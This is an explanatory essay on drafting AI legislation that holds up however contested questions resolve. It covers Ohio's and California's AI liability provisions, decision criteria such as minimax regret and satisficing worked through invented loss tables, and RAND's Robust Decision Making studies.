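# Writing AI rules that hold up whichever way contested empirical or moral questions resolve

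## What it means for a rule to hold up either way

Legislatures often have to write a rule before anyone has settled the question it depends on. In the case of artificial intelligence, informed people disagree about whether AI models are dangerous, whether they could be conscious, and whether companies infringe copyright by training them. Lawmakers can wait for an answer, legislate on a guess, or try to word the rule so that its results are acceptable whichever answer proves right. Much of the theory for the third approach comes from the study of decisions under deep uncertainty, a field with roots in military planning that analysts now apply to climate, water, transport and other areas.

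*H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in the Ohio General Assembly's 2025–2026 session, shows how much a rule's wording matters. One section declares AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and rules out considering any of them conscious or self-aware, which would be a mistake if any of them turned out to be conscious. A later section holds up either way because it makes the harm an AI system causes the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" without mentioning consciousness.

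If the declaration is false and some AI system, now or later, does have experiences, every court in the state would still have to ignore them, including in cases nobody had in mind when Claggett introduced the bill. A judge with good evidence that a company was making such a system suffer would have to proceed as though suffering were impossible. The declaration would still be valid as an ordinary legal fiction, since statutes often treat things as true whatever the facts, but it would keep producing the wrong result until the legislature repealed it. The liability section avoids this problem because an injured person can hold the owner or user responsible whether or not the machine is conscious.

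Explaining the bill's purpose, Claggett told the news outlet News From The States that courts must be able to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." The liability section achieves this without the declaration, which adds a premise that this purpose does not need. Claggett also wants a bright line between human beings, made in the image of God, and synthetic intelligence. That second purpose depends on the declaration, which no rewording of the liability section would replace. In April 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives still listed the bill as in committee. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would make the same kind of declaration.

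California has enacted a sturdier kind of rule. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The rule is narrower than the Ohio wording because it removes a defence without making anyone liable. The bill's author predicted in a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), that it "will hold up as the technology continues to evolve," which looks right at least on the question of consciousness.

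### Terms

A *contested question* is a question of fact or value that informed people disagree about and that nobody will settle before the legislature must write the rule. Each possible answer is a *state of the world*, such as "models are dangerous" or "models are not dangerous." Real answers come in degrees, so a drafter may need more than two states, but two are enough to show the logic.

*Deep uncertainty* is a stronger condition than not knowing the future. An insurer does not know which drivers will crash, but its uncertainty is not deep because it has a good idea how many will. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the forces in a system relate to one another, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes.

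In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Without well-founded probabilities, lawmakers can't reliably use the usual method of weighing each outcome by its probability and picking the best total. A lawmaker who refuses to name a probability may still act as if there were one, but a rule that is acceptable whichever way the question resolves is acceptable at any probability, so people who would never agree on the odds can still agree on the rule.

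A rule holds up either way, or is *robust*, if its results are acceptable in every state of the world considered, even if it is not the best rule in any of them. Analysts have several formal measures of acceptability, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same rule. A rule that is robust across the states its drafters listed can still fail in one they did not think of.

Robust wording is only one way to cope. Ohio's declaration would serve to illustrate the others:

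- An *adaptive rule* sets out in advance how it will change when specified evidence arrives. The legislature could enact the declaration and provide that it ceases to apply if a named scientific body reports certain findings. The report would be the *trigger*, the observable event that makes the rule change. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army, used the word "signpost" for something close to this: an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
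- A *sunset clause* makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The declaration would then expire whether or not any evidence had come in.
- A *hedge* is a provision that lawmakers adopt to limit the loss if their favoured answer proves wrong. Ohio could keep the declaration and add a ban on treating AI systems in ways that would be cruel if they could feel. Dewar and colleagues' "hedging action" has the same logic, since it prepares an organisation now for the failure of an assumption it still holds.

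### Three contested questions

Whether AI models could cause a catastrophe is mainly an empirical question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that within about a decade AI will enter a loop of improving itself and emerge with extreme capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capability does. Events will presumably answer the question eventually, though possibly through a catastrophe.

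The question of whether AI models could be conscious is partly empirical and partly moral. Whether a system has experiences seems to be a matter of fact, although researchers have no agreed test for it. Measurement alone can't settle what people would owe such a system, or whether it would be a *moral patient* (a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake).

Whether training a model on protected works infringes copyright is a legal question that courts and legislatures settle country by country, and in several countries it is still before the courts. A legislature can settle it by defining infringement, whereas it cannot settle by law whether models are safe or feel anything. A legislature that writes a robust rule on copyright is therefore often choosing to leave the question open.

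### Rules that only look robust

A vague rule holds up whichever way a contested question resolves because it requires nothing in particular. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends "incompletely theorized agreements" for AI policy, in which parties settle on a practical measure without settling the principles behind it. Many robust rules are agreements of this kind. But the paper concedes that a sloppy agreement may reflect no convergence on any policy, and gives the example "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development." Everyone can agree to that without giving anything up, but the dispute returns the first time an official has to decide what "responsible" means. Ohio's bill is similarly vague where it provides that regular evaluations or risk assessments "may be required" without naming who may require them or when. The California provision is more specific, since any lawyer can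 tell which plea it forbids.

A compromise between two camps can be worse than either camp's own rule. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about the dispute over how dangerous AI is. Measures that keep powerful AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but they concentrate the market and so worsen the more ordinary risks. Measures that spread AI widely do the reverse. A compromise law might ban the public release of some powerful models and permit the release of others much like them. If the models are dangerous, one release may be enough to do the damage, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If they are not dangerous, the law has reduced competition without any benefit.

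This is not true of every compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor call compromise healthy in research funding, presumably because a budget can be divided in a way that a release decision cannot. But a robust rule needs a measure that each side would want on its own view of the world. Later in 2025, the two joined three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The five disagree "wildly" about the long run, but they agreed, without having to compromise, that developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate the models, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. Agreement among only five writers does not prove that a measure works, but it does show that people with different forecasts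 can support the same policy.

A precautionary rule picks the worst state of the world and treats it as the true one. It gives the same result as a robust rule only when the precaution does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and often the harm is greater. A licence requirement for building powerful models is a reasonable precaution if the models are dangerous. If they are not, it shuts out small firms, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that it leaves society relying on a few companies and a few models, so that one flaw can spread everywhere. The best argument for precaution is that some losses are permanent, while a lost business opportunity usually is not, and this argument is strong where the premise is at all plausible. Precaution helps less when both errors are serious, because neither assumption is then plainly the cautious one. If lawmakers assume that AI systems are conscious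 and give them legal personhood to be safe, they may give people a machine to hide behind, which is Claggett's worry. If they assume the opposite, they may permit cruelty on a large scale.

A neutral rule takes no position on the contested question and can favour one side all the same. Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026 under which, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. The tracker's summary makes no mention of consciousness. Yet if some machine were conscious, the law would deny it the standing of a person just as surely as Ohio's declaration would. (It does leave more room, since a legislature can protect a being without making it a person, as it does with animals.)

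Copyright is a less obvious case. A statute might let the courts decide whether AI training infringes copyright and let developers keep their training data secret. Although it takes no side on infringement, this statute would help developers, because a novelist who can't find out whether a company used her books will struggle to sue, even if the courts would have ruled for her. A rule that doesn't address an issue leaves the existing arrangement in place, and that arrangement usually benefits someone.

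The liability section of the Ohio bill has the same limitation. If AI systems are conscious, it still compensates the people they injure, but it does nothing for the systems. It is robust for the purpose of holding someone responsible for the harm, but a drafter who also cared about the systems' welfare would have to add other provisions.

### A two-step test

To check any provision, find the premise it depends on, then ask what the provision does if that premise is false.

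Finding the premise is usually the harder part. Dewar and colleagues found that organisations rarely write down all the important assumptions behind their plans, and notice some of them only on reflection. They proposed that an assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, a test that carries over well to statutes. A drafter can ask whether they would want to rewrite a provision if they stopped believing the assumption behind it. Someone who came to believe that AI systems are conscious would want to rewrite Ohio's declaration but would have no reason to change the liability section. Premises tend to appear in definitions, presumptions, and anything a statute declares to be a fact.

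In the second step, the drafter keeps the provision in force, supposes the premise is false, and works out the consequences. Dewar and colleagues recommended imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and deciding what to do there. Treating the failure as certain during the exercise helps, because otherwise people go back to arguing about how likely it is. The drafter can then apply roughly the standard Narayanan and Kapoor propose, that a policy should "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" when its key assumptions turn out to be wrong.

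The Ohio bill includes a duty to notify the authorities after an AI system is involved in a death, a serious injury or major damage to property. A legislator might support this duty because they believe AI is dangerous. If that belief is false, there will be few incidents to report and the duty will cost little, so it holds up either way. A licence requirement based on the same belief costs money every year even if nothing goes wrong, so it holds up only if the legislature would accept that cost even if the models had been harmless all along.

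A provision can hold up on one premise and fail on another, so the drafter has to test it more than once. California's rule lets a defendant point to the fault of "any other person or entity," which works as long as an AI system is neither. If a later law made AI systems legal persons, a defendant might try to shift part of the blame to the system, and a court would have to reconcile that argument with the ban on using the AI's autonomy as a defense. The Ohio bill's liability section depends on there being an owner or user whom a court can reach and who can pay. The bill helps by defining "owner" broadly, to cover anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system. But if a system kept running after the company behind it had dissolved, and no one else had charge of it, the person it injured might have nobody to sue, since the bill also voids any attempt to hold the AI system itself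 liable. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would hedge against that.

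## How to measure whether a rule is robust

Four criteria cover most of the debate about whether a rule is robust: expected loss, minimax loss, minimax regret and satisficing. An invented example shows how they can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a legislature has three options for powerful AI models: pass no rule, require a licence before anyone builds such a model, or make developers disclose their safety measures while giving the government emergency powers to halt a model. The table gives society's loss under each option in made-up units.

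| Rule | Loss if models are dangerous | Loss if models are not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 |
| Licensing | 20 | 30 |
| Disclosure with emergency powers | 40 | 5 |

Licensing prevents most of the harm if models are dangerous, but it is expensive if they are not. Disclosure costs little but prevents less harm. The table assumes that everyone agrees how bad each outcome is and that the legislature chooses only once. In practice, people disagree about how bad the outcomes are, and legislatures can revise their choices.

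### Four criteria

Write $L(a,s)$ for the loss from rule $a$ in state of the world $s$.

*Expected loss* is the average of a rule's losses, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ of each state. The best rule is the one that minimises

$$\sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s).$$

If the probability of danger is $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ with no rule, $30-10p$ with licensing and $5+35p$ with disclosure. Disclosure beats no rule when $p$ is above 1/13, or about 8%, and it beats licensing when $p$ is below 5/9, or about 56%. A legislator who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore both vote for disclosure.

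*Minimax loss*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, does without probabilities. It looks only at the worst that could happen under each rule and minimises that:

$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s).$$

The worst losses are 100, 30 and 40, so the legislature would choose licensing. Wald thought this reasonable for someone who has no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019) supports him with the example of a doctor using trial data to choose between two treatments, where the worst-case criterion makes no use of the trial data, whatever they are.

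Minimax loss also counts losses that the decision can't affect. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that a planner who used it to decide how many power stations Britain needs would be influenced by the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which has nothing to do with power stations. In the AI example, suppose models turn out not to be dangerous only if AI disappoints everyone, and the resulting collapse in investment adds 60 to society's loss under every rule. The losses in the second column become 60, 90 and 65, and the worst losses become 100, 90 and 65. The legislature then switches from licensing to disclosure, even though the differences between the rules haven't changed.

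*Minimax regret*, which Savage discussed in 1951, avoids this problem by comparing each rule with the best one available in the same state. The regret of a rule is

$$R(a,s) = L(a,s) - \min_b L(b,s),$$

and the best rule is the one whose largest regret is smallest. If models are dangerous, the best available rule is licensing, with a loss of 20. If they are not, it is no rule, with a loss of 0. Subtracting these gives the regrets:

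| Rule | Regret if dangerous | Regret if not dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Licensing | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Disclosure with emergency powers | 20 | 5 | 20 |

This time the legislature would choose disclosure. The 60 units lost to an investment collapse cancel out in the subtraction, so they would not affect the choice. Manski argues that maximum regret is useful because it measures how much not knowing the true state can worsen a decision. A rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every state. Anderson and Zachary also found that minimax regret has a small practical advantage. They drew random costs, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three options in two equally likely scenarios, the same size of problem as this one. The average cost was about 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with minimax loss.

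*Satisficing* requires the legislature to set a threshold $T$ for an acceptable loss and then choose the rule that meets it in as many states as possible:

$$\max_a \#\{s : L(a,s) \le T\}.$$

If the threshold is 35, only licensing is acceptable in both states. If it is 40, disclosure is too, and if it is below 30, no rule is. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which the legislature has to defend. Satisficing is more informative with hundreds of states instead of two, because rules then differ in how many states they meet the threshold in.

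Regret also gives a precise meaning to "no-regret", a term policy writers use loosely. Strictly, a no-regret measure has zero regret in every state, so no available alternative would have done better however the question resolved. None of the three rules qualifies. Disclosure is a low-regret rule, as is the Ohio bill's duty to report serious incidents. People who call such a rule "no-regret" usually mean that little is lost if they turn out to be wrong. This loose sense doesn't specify how low the regret must be. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of decisions under deep uncertainty, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) found no account of what counts as "small regret" in the work that recommends it, and they presume that decision-makers have to set the level themselves.

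### How an option nobody chooses can change the result

Now suppose a legislator proposes banning powerful models altogether. The ban's loss is 0 if models are dangerous and 60 if they are not, because society gives up the benefits. The ban becomes the best option if models are dangerous, so every other rule's regret in that case goes up by 20.

| Rule | Regret if dangerous | Regret if not dangerous | Maximum regret |
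|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Licensing | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Disclosure with emergency powers | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Licensing now has the smallest maximum regret. A legislature that follows minimax regret would switch from disclosure to licensing because of a ban it does not intend to pass, even though the losses from licensing and disclosure have not changed.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example makes the objection look even stronger. If the legislature compares the rules two at a time, disclosure has the smaller maximum regret against licensing (20 to 25), against the ban (40 to 55) and against no rule (5 to 60), yet it loses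 when the legislature compares all four together. Anderson and Zachary show that with three or more states, pairwise comparisons can run in a circle, so that each option beats the next and the last beats the first. Expected loss also gives little support to the switch, because once the ban is available, licensing has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of danger is between about 56% and 60%.

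People can also exploit this effect. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option has a strictly lower loss than every other option in some scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option with carefully chosen losses. For example, a lobbyist who wants no rule could propose a large subsidy for AI developers, with a loss of 110 if models are dangerous and a gain of 80 if they are not. Adding the subsidy to the original three options makes the maximum regrets 80 for no rule, 110 for licensing, 85 for disclosure and 90 for the subsidy. No rule now has the lowest maximum regret, so the lobbyist gets the desired outcome even though the subsidy is not chosen.

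Manski defends minimax regret by arguing that independence of irrelevant alternatives has no value in itself, and that violating it matters only if it makes someone worse off. When minimax regret yields a single choice, that choice is never dominated, meaning no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. A legislature that switches to licensing is not being foolish, since licensing is better than disclosure if models are dangerous. The economist Amartya Sen made the related point in 1993 that whether a choice is reasonable depends on its context and can't be judged by consistency axioms alone.

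Another reply is that the ban is relevant even though nobody chooses it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a weaker version of the independence principle among the axioms that characterise its form of minimax regret. Under this version, an added option that is never strictly the best in any state can't change the choice unless the decision-maker chooses it. The ban can change the choice without being chosen because it is the best option if models are dangerous. Adding it shows that the whole loss of 40 under disclosure was avoidable, when only 20 had seemed to be. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the weaker principle also stops decoys, which are options added only to make a similar but better one look attractive, from changing the choice. For example, a salesperson could not sway someone who minimises maximum regret by placing a worse product beside the one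 they want to sell.

These replies answer the charge of irrationality, but they do less to prevent manipulation, because the lobbyist's subsidy is also the best option in one state. A subsidy that would really gain society 80 deserves attention, but that figure could be wrong, so a legislature should ask for evidence of it before including the subsidy in the comparison. It would also help to decide which options are feasible before anyone calculates regrets, though the right list may still be unclear. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, observe that when people decide in stages, it isn't obvious whether opportunities they have already passed up still belong on the list. A legislature that voted down a ban last year would have to decide whether to include it.

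Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, which makes the result less sensitive to one extreme proposal. They also prove that if a criterion depends only on the usual kind of regret, varies smoothly with it, never rewards higher regret and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Using such a criterion to solve the menu problem therefore brings back the probabilities that people use regret to avoid.

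### Robust Decision Making

Two states and four options fit in a small table, but real policies depend on many uncertain quantities at once. *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) uses computers to deal with them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed RDM at RAND and described it in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

RDM has roots in an older argument at RAND over computer simulations of war. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged their colleagues to use the simulations to predict how the conflict would go. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. RDM is a kind of answer, since planners who can't use a model to predict what will happen may still be able to use it to find out which assumptions would make a plan fail. RDM also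 drew on Dewar and colleagues' method of planning around assumptions and on scenario planning, in which people prepare for two or three imagined futures, but it uses hundreds or thousands of futures.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as a cycle:

1. The people involved in the decision list what they are uncertain about, what they could do, and how they will measure success. Analysts choose or build a computer model that connects these things.
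2. Analysts run the model many times. Each run tests one policy in one possible future, which is a particular combination of assumptions.
3. Statistical software searches the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where the policy fails from those where it succeeds. Analysts call this *scenario discovery*. A useful finding is short, such as "the policy fails when costs double and demand falls."
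4. The participants look for changes that would protect the policy under those conditions and weigh what the changes would cost. They then test the revised policy in the same way, and continue until they are satisfied with it.

The participants start with a policy and ask what would have to be true for it to be a mistake, much as in the two-step test for a statute. This reverses the usual order, in which experts first agree on a forecast and then look for a policy that suits it.

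In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later RAND tested it in 200 possible futures that differed in climate, the price of imported water, how well the agency carried out the plan, and other respects. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

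The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Scenario discovery then narrowed six uncertain factors to three. Costs were high only in futures where rainfall fell by 10% or more, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by 3% or more, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

RAND next tried an adaptive version of the plan. The agency would take the same early steps, compare supply with demand every five years, and act if the gap grew beyond a set limit. That change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which failed in 25. Adopting every improvement at the start would have removed nearly all the failures but been much harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

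These results come from a model, and they do not establish that the region ended up with cheaper or more reliable water. Mogensen and Thorstad argue more generally that nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of decisions made using RDM, so its track record can't settle whether it works better than the alternatives. The case does show that the method can find a specific weakness that a single forecast would have hidden. The figure of 120 out of 200 counts failures among the futures that the analysts chose to run, so it does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. Critics of robustness have emphasized this limitation.

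### Robust satisficing against expected value

RDM is mainly a way of exploring a decision, but its developers also recommend choosing a policy that performs reasonably well across a wide range of futures rather than the one that is best on the most likely forecast. Philosophers call this criterion *robust satisficing*, and Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively defend it.

Maximising expected value can go wrong when someone can't justify a precise probability. They could still make a best guess and choose the policy with the best average result on that guess, but the policy might be terrible on other probabilities that fit the evidence just as well. It seems unwise to rely entirely on one estimate when there was little reason to prefer it to nearby ones.

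Mogensen and Thorstad take the other estimates into account by comparing the decision to an election. Each member of a committee holds one of the probabilities that the evidence allows, and the option with the most votes wins. If members can vote only for the option that is best on their own estimate, the election uses plurality voting, which corresponds to a criterion that the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. If they can vote for every option they find acceptable, the election uses approval voting, which corresponds to robust satisficing.

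They favor approval voting mainly because it prevents similar options from splitting the vote. In the AI example without the ban, if the members' estimates of danger are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, plurality voting gives disclosure about 48% of the votes, licensing 44% and no rule 8%. If a slightly lighter disclosure law is added, with losses of 42 and 4, the two disclosure laws split their supporters. The new one gets about 27% and the old one 22%, so licensing wins with the same 44% as before. Any policy can have endless minor variants, so a criterion affected by vote splitting would often give arbitrary results.

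Approval voting avoids this problem because adding the lighter version takes no votes from the other options. If members approve of any rule with an expected loss of 25 or less, about 57% approve of the original disclosure law, 55% of the lighter version, 50% of licensing and 25% of having no rule.

This works only if the standard for approval stays the same when the available options change. RDM analysts usually define an acceptable result as one with low regret, and regret depends on what other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that judging catastrophes requires a fixed threshold anyway. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret even though the outcome was catastrophic.

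Small changes to a fixed threshold can reverse the outcome. If the committee accepts expected losses of up to 30 instead of 25, every member approves of licensing and only about 71% approve of disclosure. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may not be the best alternative to plurality voting, since other voting systems need no threshold.

The more basic objection comes from Bayesians, who hold that a rational decision-maker should represent uncertainty with probabilities and minimise expected loss. They can cite Savage's 1954 theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they were doing this. On their view, robust satisficing also relies on probabilities but leaves them unstated. An analyst who says that a rule is acceptable in "most" futures has to count futures, and counting them equally has the same effect as treating them as equally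 likely.

In the example, with a threshold of 25, each of the three original rules is acceptable in exactly one of the two states, so satisficing gives a three-way tie. Suppose the analyst divides "models are not dangerous" into two states, one in which AI is safe and useful and one in which it is safe but disappointing, and leaves the losses unchanged. Disclosure and no rule are now acceptable in two of the three states, and licensing in only one. The analyst has learned nothing new about AI, but describing one possibility in more detail has had the same effect as raising its probability from a half to two-thirds.

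Mogensen and Thorstad raise this objection themselves. They have an answer for the committee version, where the analyst counts probabilities instead of futures. If the evidence is too thin to support any single probability, there is no correct number for the committee's members to be guesses at, so giving them equal weight doesn't mean treating each as equally likely to be right. They admit that this answer is weaker than it looks, because people who work on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The answer doesn't work at all when the analyst counts futures, since exactly one future will come true. In that case, they find the charge of "smuggling in probabilities via the back door" harder to evade.

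The result of minimax regret also depends on which futures are included, even though the method does not count them. Britain's electricity system operator uses it, under the name "least worst regret", to recommend how much generating capacity the country should buy. Anderson and Zachary re-examined the 2015 recommendation, which used 19 scenarios, and found that the two most extreme scenarios alone produced the same answer, 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have varied freely between those extremes without changing it. Whoever judged which extreme scenarios were plausible enough to include had therefore in effect decided the result, even though the operator had avoided arguing about probabilities. Dent, Wilson and Zachary call the method's objectivity "illusory" for this reason in *CSNP* (2025), a note for the operator.

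The operator still uses the method, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). For one of the two auctions, however, it added 0.4 gigawatts to the result as an ad hoc "risk premium". The panel supported the addition but asked for a more formal approach to risk as the method evolves into one based fully on probabilities.

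Dent and colleagues instead recommend *robust Bayesian analysis*. The analyst assigns probabilities, varies them along with the other assumptions, and looks for a decision that remains the best or close to it throughout. They think this suits electricity planning, where people understand the possible futures fairly well. They accept that methods for deep uncertainty have a place where surprises are likely and decision-makers can't agree on probabilities. Even there, they say, it may be enough to set upper and lower limits on the probabilities. Lawmaking on AI looks much more like these cases than like electricity planning.

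Assigning a number to every uncertainty can hide a doubtful assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved taxpayers money on almost any assumption about compensation other than zero. A Bayesian could correctly reply that the agencies' mistake was to treat a doubtful assumption as certain, and that a range of probabilities would have exposed it. But RAND identified which assumption to question by searching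 for the conditions under which a policy would fail.

The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Mogensen and Thorstad quote RDM's developers as saying that the method only reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs and does not determine the best strategy. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that this is where such methods contribute most, because standard decision theory takes the list of states and options as given and offers little guidance on how to draw it up. In one of his examples, about Boston's reservoirs, analysts first worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the supply less than 95% reliable. Climate scientists then had only to judge how likely those combinations were, rather than produce a detailed forecast.

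The same method works for the AI example. With the original three rules, disclosure has the lowest expected loss for every legislator who puts the probability of danger between 8% and 56%, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure or think of themselves as Bayesians. For legislators who put it at 70%, disclosure's expected loss is only 6.5 units higher than licensing's, whereas for a colleague who puts it at 10%, licensing's is 20.5 units higher than disclosure's. Disclosure is therefore the easier compromise, provided that the legislators at 70% can accept a worse result if the danger is real, which they consider more likely than not.

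## What robustness analysis has found about AI policy

The losses used to compare licensing with disclosure were invented, which made the comparison easy. For a real policy, an analyst has to derive them from a model, and few people have tried this for AI. The fullest attempt so far, the RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), is about growth and inequality rather than safety. Sytsma used RDM to study how a government could keep the economy growing and limit inequality when nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or spread.

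### Automation incentives in thousands of futures

The study distinguishes *horizontal automation*, which gives machines tasks that people have been doing and so displaces labour, from *vertical automation*, which makes machines better at tasks they already do. A bank automates horizontally when it replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot, and vertically if it later buys a better chatbot to answer the same queries.

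The model represents policy as incentives and disincentives for automation, such as subsidies for upgrading existing systems and taxes on replacing workers. Sytsma compared 81 packages of such policies across thousands of simulated futures, which differed in factors including how fast automation proceeds, how much it raises productivity, and how far the tasks in production complement one another. Complementarity determines how much a bottleneck limits output. Automating one task does little good if the others can't keep up. A hospital that can read scans instantly, for example, still can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

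Sytsma judged the packages by annual growth in income and inequality, by regret, and by robustness. Robustness meant the probability of reaching a desired outcome across the scenarios, which is a form of satisficing. Like the failure count for the water plan, it describes only the scenarios the analyst chose to run.

For every objective Sytsma considered, all the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation. A legislator who cares mainly about growth and one who cares mainly about inequality could therefore both vote for those incentives, at least if they both accept the model.

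Good packages differed more in how they treated horizontal automation, the spread of machines into new tasks. Some strongly encouraged both it and upgrades, while others encouraged upgrades but held it back. Which was better depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help from policy. A government would need to find out both before it could choose between the packages.

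The results also depended on how much growth the government wanted. Several packages could deliver moderate growth. As the target rose towards growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy, fewer packages could reach it, and those needed increasingly specific technological conditions. This was true even when the government accepted more inequality. A government with a modest growth target can therefore be wrong about more things and still meet it.

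Sytsma recommends considering an "asymmetric" policy that strongly encourages vertical automation and moderately restrains horizontal automation, particularly if the goal is to keep growth at or above its historical rate while managing inequality. A RAND newsletter, *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025), presented both parts as what the findings suggest. But the evidence is stronger for the incentive for vertical automation, which appears in every best package, while the case for the restraint depends on the objective and the two uncertain factors. A legislature that wanted only the robust part could enact the incentive now and decide about the restraint later.

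It would still have to define vertical automation. Sytsma suggests working through existing channels such as taxes, professional standards and labour organisations, but also calls for research into ways of telling the two kinds apart within a firm or industry. The distinction is clear in a model but much harder to draw in a tax return. The bank's better chatbot might also handle complaints that staff used to deal with, and a tax credit for upgrades would give the bank a strong reason to call the whole purchase an upgrade.

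### The limits of a single model

All 81 packages went through the same economic model. Changing its parameters shows what happens if automation is faster or tasks are more complementary, but not what happens if the theory behind the model is wrong. In a different model, displaced workers might stop buying what firms sell, so that competing firms automate more than is good even for their owners. Better AI could make that problem worse, and a subsidy for vertical automation might then look much less attractive.

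The study also covers only economic policy, not the safety of AI models, their possible welfare or the rights of authors, so "robust" here means robust to economic uncertainty. Someone who thinks advanced models are dangerous might object to the measure that did best, since a strong incentive to improve automated systems could also speed up the development of dangerous ones.

A later RAND study shows how much can depend on leaving safety out. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI systems do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, and did not search for a robust policy. On average, the economy grew 3.8 percentage points faster each year in the Agent World and was about 3.6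 times larger by 2045. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points. The average is higher because some runs produced explosive growth, with an economy several orders of magnitude larger.

These figures assume that developers have solved the safety problem, so they apply only if agents aren't dangerous. Sytsma estimates that, to be worthwhile, giving up agents until 2045 would have to bring benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost twenty years of GDP and that confining AI to tools would certainly prevent it. On a rough expected-loss calculation, the restriction would be worthwhile if agents carried a risk of catastrophe above a threshold of 6% to 14%, depending on the same attitudes to risk. This would give people who disagree about the danger a common threshold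 to argue about.

### Robustness that nobody has tested

Most claims that an AI policy is robust rest on judgement rather than simulation. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, considers whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. According to its summary, the case for starting to act now "doesn't depend on knowing which." This may well be true, since some preparations are useful in any labour market, but to judge the claim a reader needs to know which actions are meant and how each would turn out in all three cases.

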